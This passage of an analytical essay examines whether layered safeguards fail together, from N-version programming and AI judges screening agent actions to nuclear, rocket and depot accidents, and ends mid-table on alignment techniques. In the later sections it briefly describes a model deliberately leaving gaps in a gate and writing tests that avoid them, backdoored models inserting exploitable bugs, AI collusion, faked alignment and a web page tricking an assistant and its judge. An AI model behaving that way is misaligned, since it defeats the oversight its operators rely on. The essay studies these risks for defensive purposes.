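Programs that shared a mistake didn't always fail together, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the numbers are rounded. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight tests.

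Using three versions together still cut the average failure rate, from about 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a group of three. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, and said they didn't know whether the result would extend to others.

This modest claim started a long argument. Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the problem was too small, the testing was inadequate and the student programmers had worked too casually. They expected that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They had found very few identical faults in their own project, which had six programs in six languages.

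Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults misses the point. Many of their coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs that happened to be triggered by the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this, since it requires only that an input be hard. According to Knight and Leveson, their critics had never tested whether failures coincided. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since tested twenty programs developed by a process close to the one the critics favoured, and had also rejected independence. This is Knight and Leveson's side of the dispute, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss.

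Another objection matters more for gates. Mark Joseph, one of Avizienis's former students, argued that if most of the versions fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the system gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has still failed, which is certainly true of an aircraft's controls. Joseph has a point about email gates, which can treat disagreement as a refusal. But a gate can only answer "allow" or "deny", so two gates that are both wrong about an email give the same wrong answer.

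### The same experiment with AI agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five coding tools with 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests and went on to a million more.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed. Among the rest, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The gap was wider for the 17 Rust programs, for which Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures when about five were expected.

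Those 419 come from a mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. The circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program with the mistake reports that they don't.

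Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation is fair for two conditions about angles, where the specification allows two methods that disagree in borderline cases. But the question about circles seems clear enough, and the agents used the wrong circle.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, with majority voting. The mean number of failures in a million tests fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for groups, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. This is a weaker case for voting than they suggest, because more than half of the 387.44 comes from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and voting is very good at dealing with one bad program.

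Voting could not remove the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. A group of three gets those tests wrong if it contains at least two of the 18, because they outvote the third program even when it is right. This is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups. These tests therefore cause an average of 130.96 failures per group (5,406 × 419 / 17,296), which is nearly all of the 130.99 that remained.

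Larger groups reduce the risk only slowly. A program picked at random has a 37.5 per cent chance of being one of the 18 that made the mistake. The chance that these programs form a majority is about 31 per cent in a random group of three and about 27 per cent in a group of five. If more than half of the programs had made the mistake, larger groups would have done worse than single programs.

Letting any one of several gates refuse an email is better than majority voting, because a bad email then gets through only if every gate is wrong about it. Only 816 of the groups of three, or 4.7 per cent, consist entirely of programs from the 18. However, the scientist then has to deal with every gate's false alarms, and this arrangement still does nothing about Dana, because every gate has the same list.

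Choosing a better author would have worked better than either arrangement. OpenAI's Codex contributed 11 programs to the experiment, and none of them failed a test. But Ron and colleagues learned this only by running a million tests against a reference program, and someone writing a new gate is unlikely to have a reference program.

One old missile problem is a narrow basis for conclusions about AI. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests programs from twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three prompt styles. It excludes programs that failed basic tests. Of the rest, 88 per cent on average passed every test for their problem. Voting among three programs raised the figure to 90 per cent, and voting among five raised it to 91 per cent.

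Groups of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and groups of five achieved 44 per cent. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the figures were 27 and 24 per cent. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so asking one model several times in different words is a poor substitute for asking several models. No combination did better than the best model alone, which got 98 per cent of its programs fully right.

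Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. Some that failed on different tests had the same underlying error. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on the same kind of shortcut, using overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged. Two layers can therefore look more independent in a small set of tests than they are.

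The stronger models in this study shared fewer failures with other models, but other researchers have found that errors become more alike as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models of the time, partly because of cost, so their result doesn't settle how the best current models behave.

### When related models write the agent, the gate and its tests

AI now writes a large share of new software, including gates. The scientist's office might use the same model to write the gate, write its tests, and run the email assistant. If the model leaves calendar invitations out of the gate's rules, it will probably leave them out of the tests too. The gate then passes every test, and the office has no reason to suspect a problem.

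*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes this with Littlewood and Miller's formula. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the builder leaves a certain kind of flaw in case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the tester misses that flaw if it is there. If the two work separately on each case, the chance that a flaw escapes both is E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*). Two unconnected companies may still use the same model, or models trained on the same public code, and the covariance is then likely to be positive. Ghanem therefore regards a different vendor's name as weak evidence of independence.

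Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the problem. Someone other than the builder plants flaws in a set of programs, and the office records the share the tester misses. It then records the share of the builder's own flaws that the tester misses and divides the second rate by the first. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tester misses 10 per cent of the planted flaws but 60 per cent of the builder's own. The ratio is 6, and an office that had checked its tester only on planted flaws would expect a sixth of the flaws that remain.

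Nobody has yet measured this for one family of models that builds, defends and attacks the same software, and Ghanem calls the claim that they fail together a hypothesis. Besides the two coding experiments, two studies that Ghanem cites offer suggestive evidence. In an analysis of about 331,000 C programs, nine models made broadly the same errors. In the other study, AI judges recognised their own writing and scored it more generously than people did. A ratio of 1 would be surprising, but we don't know how far above 1 it is.

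A positive covariance is more dangerous when an attacker can choose the inputs, because the averages in these formulas assume ordinary use. In the earlier example, where 1 per cent of inputs had a θ of 0.1, a program failed once in a thousand inputs and a pair failed together once in 10,000. If an attacker sends only the hard inputs, a single program fails on one in ten and the pair on one in a hundred. If the builder and the tester share a complete blind spot, a single input from it is enough to cause a failure.

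So far the shared failures have been accidents. A model working against its operators could also deliberately leave a gap in the gate and write tests that avoid it. The agent, the gate and the tests would then fail for the same reason, much as if β were 1. The arrangement is dangerous even if today's models would not do this. Ghanem cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to insert exploitable bugs under a certain condition, and later safety training did not remove the behavior.

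Proofs are especially useful here because a proof checker such as Dafny applies the same rules whoever wrote the program, and those rules are not learned from the model's training data. If a model writes a gate that breaks the specification, by accident or on purpose, the proof should fail. Fuzzers have a similar advantage, because a crash counts as a failure whatever the author believed. But if the model also writes the specification, as in the PocketFlow experiment, the proofs will not catch a gap in it. A person therefore has to decide what the specification should require, and Ghanem would leave that authority with people for the same reason.

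A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. Someone who reads the model's list of test cases first is likely to think along the same lines and forget invitations too. Ghanem recommends that people form their own view before they see the model's, and cites evidence that this reduces their reliance on AI answers. The scientist would therefore write down the awkward cases before opening the model's test file.

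Knight and Leveson similarly ended their original paper by observing that hardware designers look for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. The scientist's office could begin by recording who or what wrote each layer, which documents the author worked from and which machine the layer runs on. If the same model or list of project members appears beside every layer, the office has found a cause that could defeat them all.

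## Whether a rule-based gate and AI judges miss the same actions

An office that knows who or what wrote each of its layers can guess which layers will fail together. To find out, it has to test every layer on the same bad actions and count the misses. In October 2026, Yang ran this test on one rule-based layer and four AI judges in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*.

The test set has 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands, database queries and changes to cloud accounts. Of these, 560 are labeled as actions to block, 379 as actions to allow and 180 as actions to warn about. The rule layer, which comes from an open-source tool that Yang (2026) describes in *AgentTrust*, has 174 rules that each search an action's text for a particular pattern. The judges are GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Yang hid the written description of each action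 from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. Nobody rewrote the actions to get past a particular layer, so the results don't measure how the layers would do against an attacker who adapts.

These rules are a cruder gate than the scientist's address list, because they look for known dangers and let through whatever they don't recognise.

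### Two pairs of layers

On their own, the rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4 per cent) and Claude Opus missed 59 (10.5 per cent). Seven actions (1.3 per cent) were missed by both, compared with about eight (1.4 per cent) expected if the two failed independently.

Claude Haiku also missed 59 actions. Multiplying Haiku's and Opus's miss rates gives an expected overlap of about six actions, or 1.1 per cent, but both models missed the same 29, or 5.2 per cent.

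Opus missed 9 per cent of the 75 actions that got past the rules. That is close to its usual rate, so a miss by the rules was almost no help in predicting whether Opus would miss the same action. But Opus missed 49 per cent of the 59 actions that got past Haiku, nearly five times its usual rate.

To compare pairs with different miss rates, Yang converts each result into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent, equally good layers that would let through as much as the real ones do:

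*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so *g* is 59/560, or 0.105, and its logarithm is −2.25. Their joint miss rate is 29/560, or 0.052, with a logarithm of −2.96. Dividing −2.96 by −2.25 gives about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, *g* is 0.119 and the same calculation gives 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means they missed slightly fewer actions together than they would if their misses were independent.

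The number needs to be compared with its floor, the value it takes when the better layer's misses are all among the worse layer's misses. The worse layer then adds nothing, and the joint miss rate equals the better layer's rate. The floor is 1 when the two miss rates are equal and higher when they differ. For example, if one layer misses 50 per cent of bad actions and the other misses 5 per cent, all of them among the first layer's misses, the joint miss rate is 5 per cent and *g* is about 16 per cent. The formula then gives 1.6, even though the first layer adds nothing. A pair that scores 1.6 may therefore be fairly independent or not independent at all, depending on the two miss rates.

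For the six pairs of judges, *n* ranged from 1.2 to 1.6, while for the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge, it ranged from 1.8 to 2.1. Using a judge from another company helped little. Pairs of DeepSeek's model with another judge, which Yang tested on two of the three collections in the set, had an *n* between 1.3 and 1.4.

Yang requested one version of Opus, but an older version answered 50 of the 112 batches, usually with no sign except a field in the log. Yang then repeated the test with fixed versions of the three Claude models. Sonnet's misses fell from 95 to 21, mostly because the version was different, but the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. A single judge's miss rate can evidently change a lot from one version to the next, so an office shouldn't rely on last year's figure.

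### How far the rules' apparent independence holds up

The three collections differ in how familiar they were to the people who wrote the rules.

| Collection | Actions to block | Missed by the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own test set, used to tune the rules | 129 | 8 (6.2%) |
| A later set by the same project, used to patch the rules | 344 | 21 (6.1%) |
| An unfamiliar set, mostly about cloud services | 87 | 46 (52.9%) |

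On the unfamiliar collection, the rules missed more than half of the actions they should have stopped. Even if their misses were independent of those of a judge paired with them, they would let through about the same share of what the judge missed. Yang had planned to headline the finding that a judge does better paired with rules than with a second judge. This held in all twelve comparisons on the second collection when requests for human review counted as misses. On the unfamiliar collection it held in at most one of twelve, and Yang withdrew the headline.

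Combining the three collections also makes the rules look more independent of Opus than they may be. If we treat the collections as one and assume independence, we would expect eight joint misses, close to the seven observed. The published correlations imply that Opus missed about 11 of the dangerous actions in the first collection, 47 in the second and only one in the third. The rules did worst in the third, where Opus did best. If the two were independent within each collection, we would expect 0.7 joint misses in the first, 2.9 in the second and 0.5 in the third, or about four in total rather than seven.

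Seven against four could easily be chance, but the odds ratios for all four rule pairs rise when Yang allows for differences between the collections. The odds ratio divides the odds that the judge misses an action the rules missed by the odds that it misses an action the rules caught. A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent. For the rule pairs, the ratio is between 0.7 and 2.2 on the combined data and between 1.7 and 4.0 after the adjustment. None of these ratios is clearly different from 1. For Haiku and Opus, the same adjustment only lowers the ratio from 15 to 13, so the link between those two judges is real.

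Failing to find a link does not show that there is none, so Yang also tested for the absence of one. To pass, a pair's plausible range for the odds ratio had to lie between one half and 2, a limit Yang set in advance. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed, and three had so few joint misses that they would have failed even with a measured ratio of exactly 1. All four passed an easier test, but Yang discarded it as too lenient because the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, with an odds ratio of 8.5. The rules and Opus had seven joint misses, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. The top of that range is nearly twice the 1.4 per cent expected from multiplying their separate miss rates.

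Yang got a less favourable result when running the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from another research team. Every layer missed most of them. The rule pairs were a little less than halfway from their floor to full independence, compared with nearly all the way on the main data. The judge pairs were only 11 to 19 per cent of the way. Most of the rules' extra joint misses seemed to come from code that was hard for every layer, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict.

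### When a layer asks for help

Besides "allow", "warn" and "block", a layer can return "review", which passes the action to a person. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and no other layer did so for more than 17. The figures for the two main pairs count a review as a catch, which gives GPT-5.5 a miss rate of 1.4 per cent and makes it by far the best judge. If a review counts as a miss, its rate is 9.8 per cent, similar to the other judges' rates.

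Yang lists five conclusions that "reversed" depending on whether a review counted as a catch, and counting it always favoured GPT-5.5. "Reversed" is too strong for some of them. The apparent benefit of pairing Claude with another company's model, for example, only halved. But the changes are large enough to mislead a buyer. As a fourth judge behind the three Claude models, GPT-5.5 seemed to catch 21 actions that they had all missed, but in eight of those cases it had only asked for a person to look.

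The right way to count reviews depends on how the scientist handles them, and the study has no data on that. A review may be as good as a block if the scientist reads each flagged email carefully, but it is the same as "allow" if the scientist approves everything to clear the queue.

### Why better rules added nothing

Yang also tested an extra set of rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's misses from 75 to 56. But the extra rules caught nothing new for a system that already had three judges. Of the 19 newly caught actions, 17 were in the unfamiliar collection, and each of the four judges had already caught all 17. Every group of three judges had already caught the other two.

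A June sequel to the original report on the tool, with the same main title, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), helps to explain why. It distinguishes dangers that are visible in the text of an action from those that depend on its purpose. A command that deletes an entire disk looks dangerous, and a rule can search for it. A command that reads a stored password may be identical whether an engineer is fixing a fault or a thief is stealing the password, so a rule that checks only the text cannot tell the two apart. The extra rules raised the layer's accuracy on the unfamiliar collection from 48 to 56 per cent, but left it unchanged for databases, monitoring tools and software packages, where purpose matters most.

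More rules of the same type mostly catch more actions that look dangerous, which an AI judge will usually catch too. If the scientist's office adds a rule against emailing any file called "passwords", the gate's miss rate falls, but the judge would probably have flagged that email anyway.

The extra rules even made the layer look less independent. On the unfamiliar collection, its scores with the four judges fell from between 1.7 and 2.0 to between 1.5 and 1.8. The number of joint misses hadn't changed. The rules had simply stopped missing actions that the judges found easy, so the joint misses became a larger share of those that remained. (This is one set of rules, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant.)

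The opposite error is also possible. If reviews count as misses, GPT-5.5 alone had a miss rate of 9.8 per cent, compared with 13.9 per cent for the original rules. But of the 32 actions that the three Claude judges together missed, the rules caught 28 and GPT-5.5 caught 13. Anyone choosing the next layer by its own miss rate would have added GPT-5.5 and caught fewer than half as many of these actions. Most of them came from the project that wrote the rules, so the rules' advantage would probably be smaller elsewhere.

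A layer therefore needs competence as well as independence, meaning that it has to catch a good share of the bad actions. A gate that blocked emails by coin toss would be independent of any judge but useless, because it would block harmless emails as often as harmful ones.

### Errors that AI judges share

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same clustering of errors among language models on quite different tasks. They looked at 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

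*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers and correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The paper also reports that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes are similar to their own. If that carries over to actions, a judge may be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

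Yang couldn't settle how much of the judges' overlap comes from the difficulty of the actions. The estimates range from 32 to 62 per cent, depending on which other layers one uses to decide whether an action is hard.

Large panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula from survey statistics, *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), gives the number of effective votes for *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 have 2.2 effective votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would have no more than 2.6. These figures aren't directly comparable to Yang's number of layers, which is a different quantity.

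All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of these errors are debatable. But on a second task, which had fixed answers, the panel again counted for about two independent votes. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two models came from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

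Newer models have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers is better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The errors of these and other leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were not very accurate, and the larger panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies alone.

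The researchers also found that monitoring only the average correlation can be misleading. They changed some of the correct answers so that one group of judges with a shared bias was wrong together more often. The majority became less reliable, but the correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent.

### What this supports about mixing mechanisms

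These studies suggest that a second AI judge isn't worth adding for an office that already has a good one. It may still catch some of what the first misses, as Haiku did with half of Opus's misses, but it will catch much less than its own miss rate suggests.

The case for adding rules to a judge is promising but weaker than the two headline pairs make it look. Rules and judges seem to miss different actions more often than two judges do, and this held in every collection that could show a difference, including the outside one. But we can't yet say that rules and judges fail independently.

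Giving a judge a different design doesn't by itself ensure that it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary AI judges with "decision models", which don't write any text and only give a probability for each permitted answer. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong about a piece of writing, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 87 and 48 per cent. Many of Jev's confident errors were on questions where the human raters disagreed too, but that doesn't explain all of them.

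Both of their systems learned from data, and may have learned some of the same mistakes. Yang's rules didn't learn from data, which may be why they did better as partners, but nobody has tested this explanation. Yang compared only one usable set of rules with chat models, and notes that other fixed mechanisms, such as gates that grant an agent specific permissions, remain unmeasured.

The scientist's address list is one of those unmeasured mechanisms. It should handle unfamiliar cases better than Yang's rules, and a judge could still catch some of the harmful emails to listed colleagues.

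Extra layers also add false alarms. On the unfamiliar collection, Yang found that the rules flagged 22.4 per cent of the harmless actions, while GPT-5.5 flagged 6.9 per cent and two of the Claude judges each flagged less than 2 per cent. After a month of that many interruptions, an office may well switch the rules off.

The most useful test for a new layer is to collect the bad actions that the existing layers let through and count how many the new one stops. The test has to start with many bad actions, because good systems let few through. The rules and all four judges together missed two of Yang's 560 bad actions, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate from 0.04 to 1.3 per cent.

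## Overstated independence in industrial safety and in AI safety

If Yang's five layers failed independently, multiplying their miss rates would predict about 0.002 joint misses among the 560 dangerous actions, but there were two. Engineers in older industries made the same kind of prediction about reactors, rockets and fuel depots. Accidents led them to distrust these calculations, and they now have records of how often backups fail together.

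### Three accidents

On 22 March 1975 a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, in a cable room directly below the control room that two reactors shared. The cables served both the reactors' safety systems and their backups. As Lochbaum recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the fire disabled all emergency core cooling for one reactor and most of it for the other. The chance of losing every system therefore couldn't be smaller than the chance of a serious fire in that room. An analyst who gave each cooling system its own small chance of failure and multiplied those chances would have arrived at too small a number.

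Workers improvised a water supply that day. *Fission Stories #98*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), credits them with preventing two meltdowns, though UCS is an advocacy group and Lochbaum also wrote for it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed a group to draw lessons from the fire. In *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976) noted that many things that seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before it.

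The shared cause of failure was the cables' location, so the remedy was to separate them. According to NEI Magazine, a trade publication, plants had to put at least 20 feet of clear space between the cables of a safety system and those of its backup, or else protect them with fire barriers and active fire protection. The NRC adopted its new fire rules in 1980, but UCS reports that about two decades later NRC inspectors found many reactors still didn't comply. While a reactor was out of compliance, any safety calculation that relied on the required separation was wrong.

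The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Each joint between the sections of its booster rockets had two rubber rings, one behind the other, to hold in the burning gas. When a booster ignited, the pressure inside bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to fill. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and no shuttle had launched on such a cold morning. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that hot gas had got past both rings in one joint.

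The two rings were made of the same material, were at the same temperature and sat in the same joint, which was moving beneath them. NASA had already partly recognised this problem in 1982, when it stopped classifying the second ring as a backup because the ring might not seal once the gap had opened. But a problem-tracking system at one of its centres still listed the joint as redundant five weeks after the accident.

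On the first Ariane 5 rocket, which flew on 4 June 1996, the same software fault stopped both navigation units. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, states that one unit was active and the other on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight, both tried to convert a value related to horizontal motion into a type of number that could not hold it. They stopped at almost the same time, and the rocket veered off course and exploded.

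The program came from Ariane 4, and the part that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, and because they thought those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Both copies of the unit stopped, and any additional copies would have stopped too.

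### How often backups fail together

Accidents show that shared causes exist, but not how common they are. According to NEA's *ICDE Project Report* (2025), failures from shared causes are so rare that most countries don't have enough of them to analyse. A group of countries with nuclear power has therefore pooled its records since the 1990s. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The nine current members operate 202 reactors, almost half the world's total.

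The database holds 2,197 events in which one cause impaired two or more components. In 173 of them (8 per cent), every redundant component failed. In another 267 (12 per cent), at least two components failed completely but others didn't. In the remaining 80 per cent, by the project's definitions, at most one component failed completely, and the others were degraded or starting to deteriorate.

A group of similar components has an event of this kind about once in a hundred years, and the published counts imply that all of its components fail about once in 1,200 years. Emergency diesel generators had 36 complete failures in 7,259 group-years, or about one per group every 200 years. Chatri and colleagues report that complete failures were caused mainly by human actions in design or operation, rather than by manufacturing defects.

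The database has only ten events for digital control equipment, but five of them were complete. One would expect a high share if identical software caused the failures, as on Ariane 5. However, ten events are too few to establish a rate, and the project's members intend to use them mainly for qualitative lessons.

Oil and gas engineers had little data of their own and relied mostly on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and met each installation's staff for several days to work out why equipment had failed. They concentrated on dangerous failures that stay hidden until somebody tests the equipment or needs it, and estimated beta factors from these.

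| Equipment | Beta factor in the 2013 handbook | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 5% | 12% |
| Pressure safety valves | 5% | 11% |
| Fire dampers | 5% | 20% |
| Gas detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 6% | 15% |

Every new estimate is more than twice the old one, so a reliable pair is at least about twice as likely to fail together as the handbook implied.

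Many of the causes were mundane. Eleven valves failed to close because someone had installed a type that opens on failure instead of one that closes. Staff often did not recognise a shared cause, even when several alarms had indicated the same fault.

The estimates depend a good deal on how one counts. Hauge and colleagues found 54 hidden failures of level transmitters, which measure how full a tank is. Thirteen of these, or 24 per cent, belonged to three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. The largest event accounts for most of that share. Treating each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 13 per cent, and a third method gives 18. They settled on 15 per cent for all transmitters. They also counted joint failures of equipment in separate safety systems, which makes the simplest estimate too high for true backups. The figure for shutdown valves ranged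 from 5 per cent at some installations to 40 per cent at others, so the average may be a poor guide to any one site.

Buying backups of a different design is a common remedy, but Hauge and colleagues warn that the more kinds of device a site has, the less familiar its technicians will be with each.

### Independence on paper

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the resulting vapour cloud exploded. Operators of similar depots then had to work out how reliable their protection against overfilling needed to be. Most used layers-of-protection analysis, in which the analyst estimates how often something goes wrong, multiplies that by the chance that each layer fails to stop it, and compares the result with a target.

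*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written for the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined 15 of these analyses and described seven in detail. It found that many failed to show that their layers were independent, but it doesn't give a number. The descriptions suggest that all seven counted the same component or person more than once. At one depot, two alarms depended on the same controller, and at another, a single operator had to respond to both alarms.

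One analysis estimated how often a ship would arrive with too much kerosene and overfill a tank. It assumed 25 deliveries a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the ship carried more than the amount on its papers, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an outside inspector missed the difference, and a 1 in 10 chance that the tank operator missed it too. Multiplying these figures gives one such event in 400,000 years, before counting the alarms. Chambers and colleagues doubted that the steps were independent. They also suspected that the analysis had counted the operator twice, because the first protection layer was also somebody watching the tank gauge.

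At a depot that received petrol by rail and pipeline, replacing several figures with more realistic ones raised the estimated frequency of the accident about twentyfold. Shared components were only one of the problems with the original estimate. Such errors didn't always lead to bad decisions, since 11 of the 15 analyses still recommended a new or better protection system.

An industry group published guidance in 2009 that took these findings into account, and the depots submitted new analyses. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that the handling of dependence was again a common problem, though it doesn't count the cases either. It mentions an engineer who didn't know where the company's error probabilities came from and remembered only that the company had always used them. The problem persists. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes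 a unit that overflowed with petrol because its overfill protection depended on the ordinary control system, and both failed together.

### What a layer has to show before it counts

The reviewers let an analyst multiply by a layer's failure probability only if the layer meets certain conditions:

- It shares no component or person with another layer, unless the shared part is far less likely to fail than the rest.
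- The event it guards against doesn't disable it. An alarm that depends on the tank gauge earns nothing if the accident starts with a broken gauge.
- Its failure probability covers everything it needs to do its job, from the sensor to the valve, including any operator. Three parts with 3.5, 1.5 and 5 dangerous failures per million hours make a system with 10.
- If it's an ordinary control system, not built to the safety standard, the analyst may not claim that it fails less than one time in ten, whatever a detailed calculation shows.
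- It exists. One analysis took credit for vapour detectors that the depot had not yet installed.

The scientist's gate and AI judge supposedly miss one bad email in a thousand each. They need to stop the assistant when a web page persuades it to send a private file to a stranger. This attack doesn't disable the gate, as long as the assistant can't edit the address list. But if the judge runs on the same model as the assistant, the text that fooled the assistant may well fool the judge too, so a strict assessor would give the judge no credit against this attack.

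The office also has to include every part of the gate in its estimate of the failure rate. Its figure of one in a thousand may come from testing only the code that compares addresses. But the gate also needs a parser, a mail program that sends exactly what the gate approved, and somebody who removes people from the list when they leave. If each of the four parts fails once in a thousand emails, the gate fails about four times in a thousand.

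Two layers can also fail together if they depend on the same person. If the judge refers doubtful emails to the scientist, who also keeps the list, one wrong belief the scientist holds about Dana defeats both layers. The scientist is in the same position as the operator who had to answer both alarms.

Under the industrial limit, the office could claim no better than one miss in ten for each layer, because it has no record of how either performs. Both layers would then miss one time in a hundred if they are independent, but one time in ten if both depend on the scientist. Nobody wrote this limit for email gates, and a small gate with a proof may merit a better figure, but the office would have to produce evidence for it.

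### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

AI developers also rely on layered safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth. It also quotes the 2025 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". The report's 2026 edition presents layered safeguards as a way to make AI systems more robust.

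Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the risk that all of them fail is one in ten billion, a hundred million times lower than the risk with the single technique. But if they always fail together, the risk is 0.1, which is ten times higher than with the single technique.

To find out which is closer to the truth, they examined seven techniques:

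- *Human feedback* (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly.
- *AI feedback* (RLAIF) does the same with ratings from an AI that follows written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains a capable model under a less capable supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform its teacher.
- In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into pieces that weaker AIs can manage, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.
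- *Representation engineering* looks inside a model for patterns that go with a concept such as honesty, and alters them.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

For each technique, they asked whether each of seven conditions would give it a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions are that developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept a less capable system; that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; that models learn early in training to fake good behaviour; that AIs collude; that narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly; that judging an answer is no easier than producing it; and that good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. In their table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to that condition.

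| Technique | Cost | Capability | Faking | Collusion | Narrow training | Judging | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
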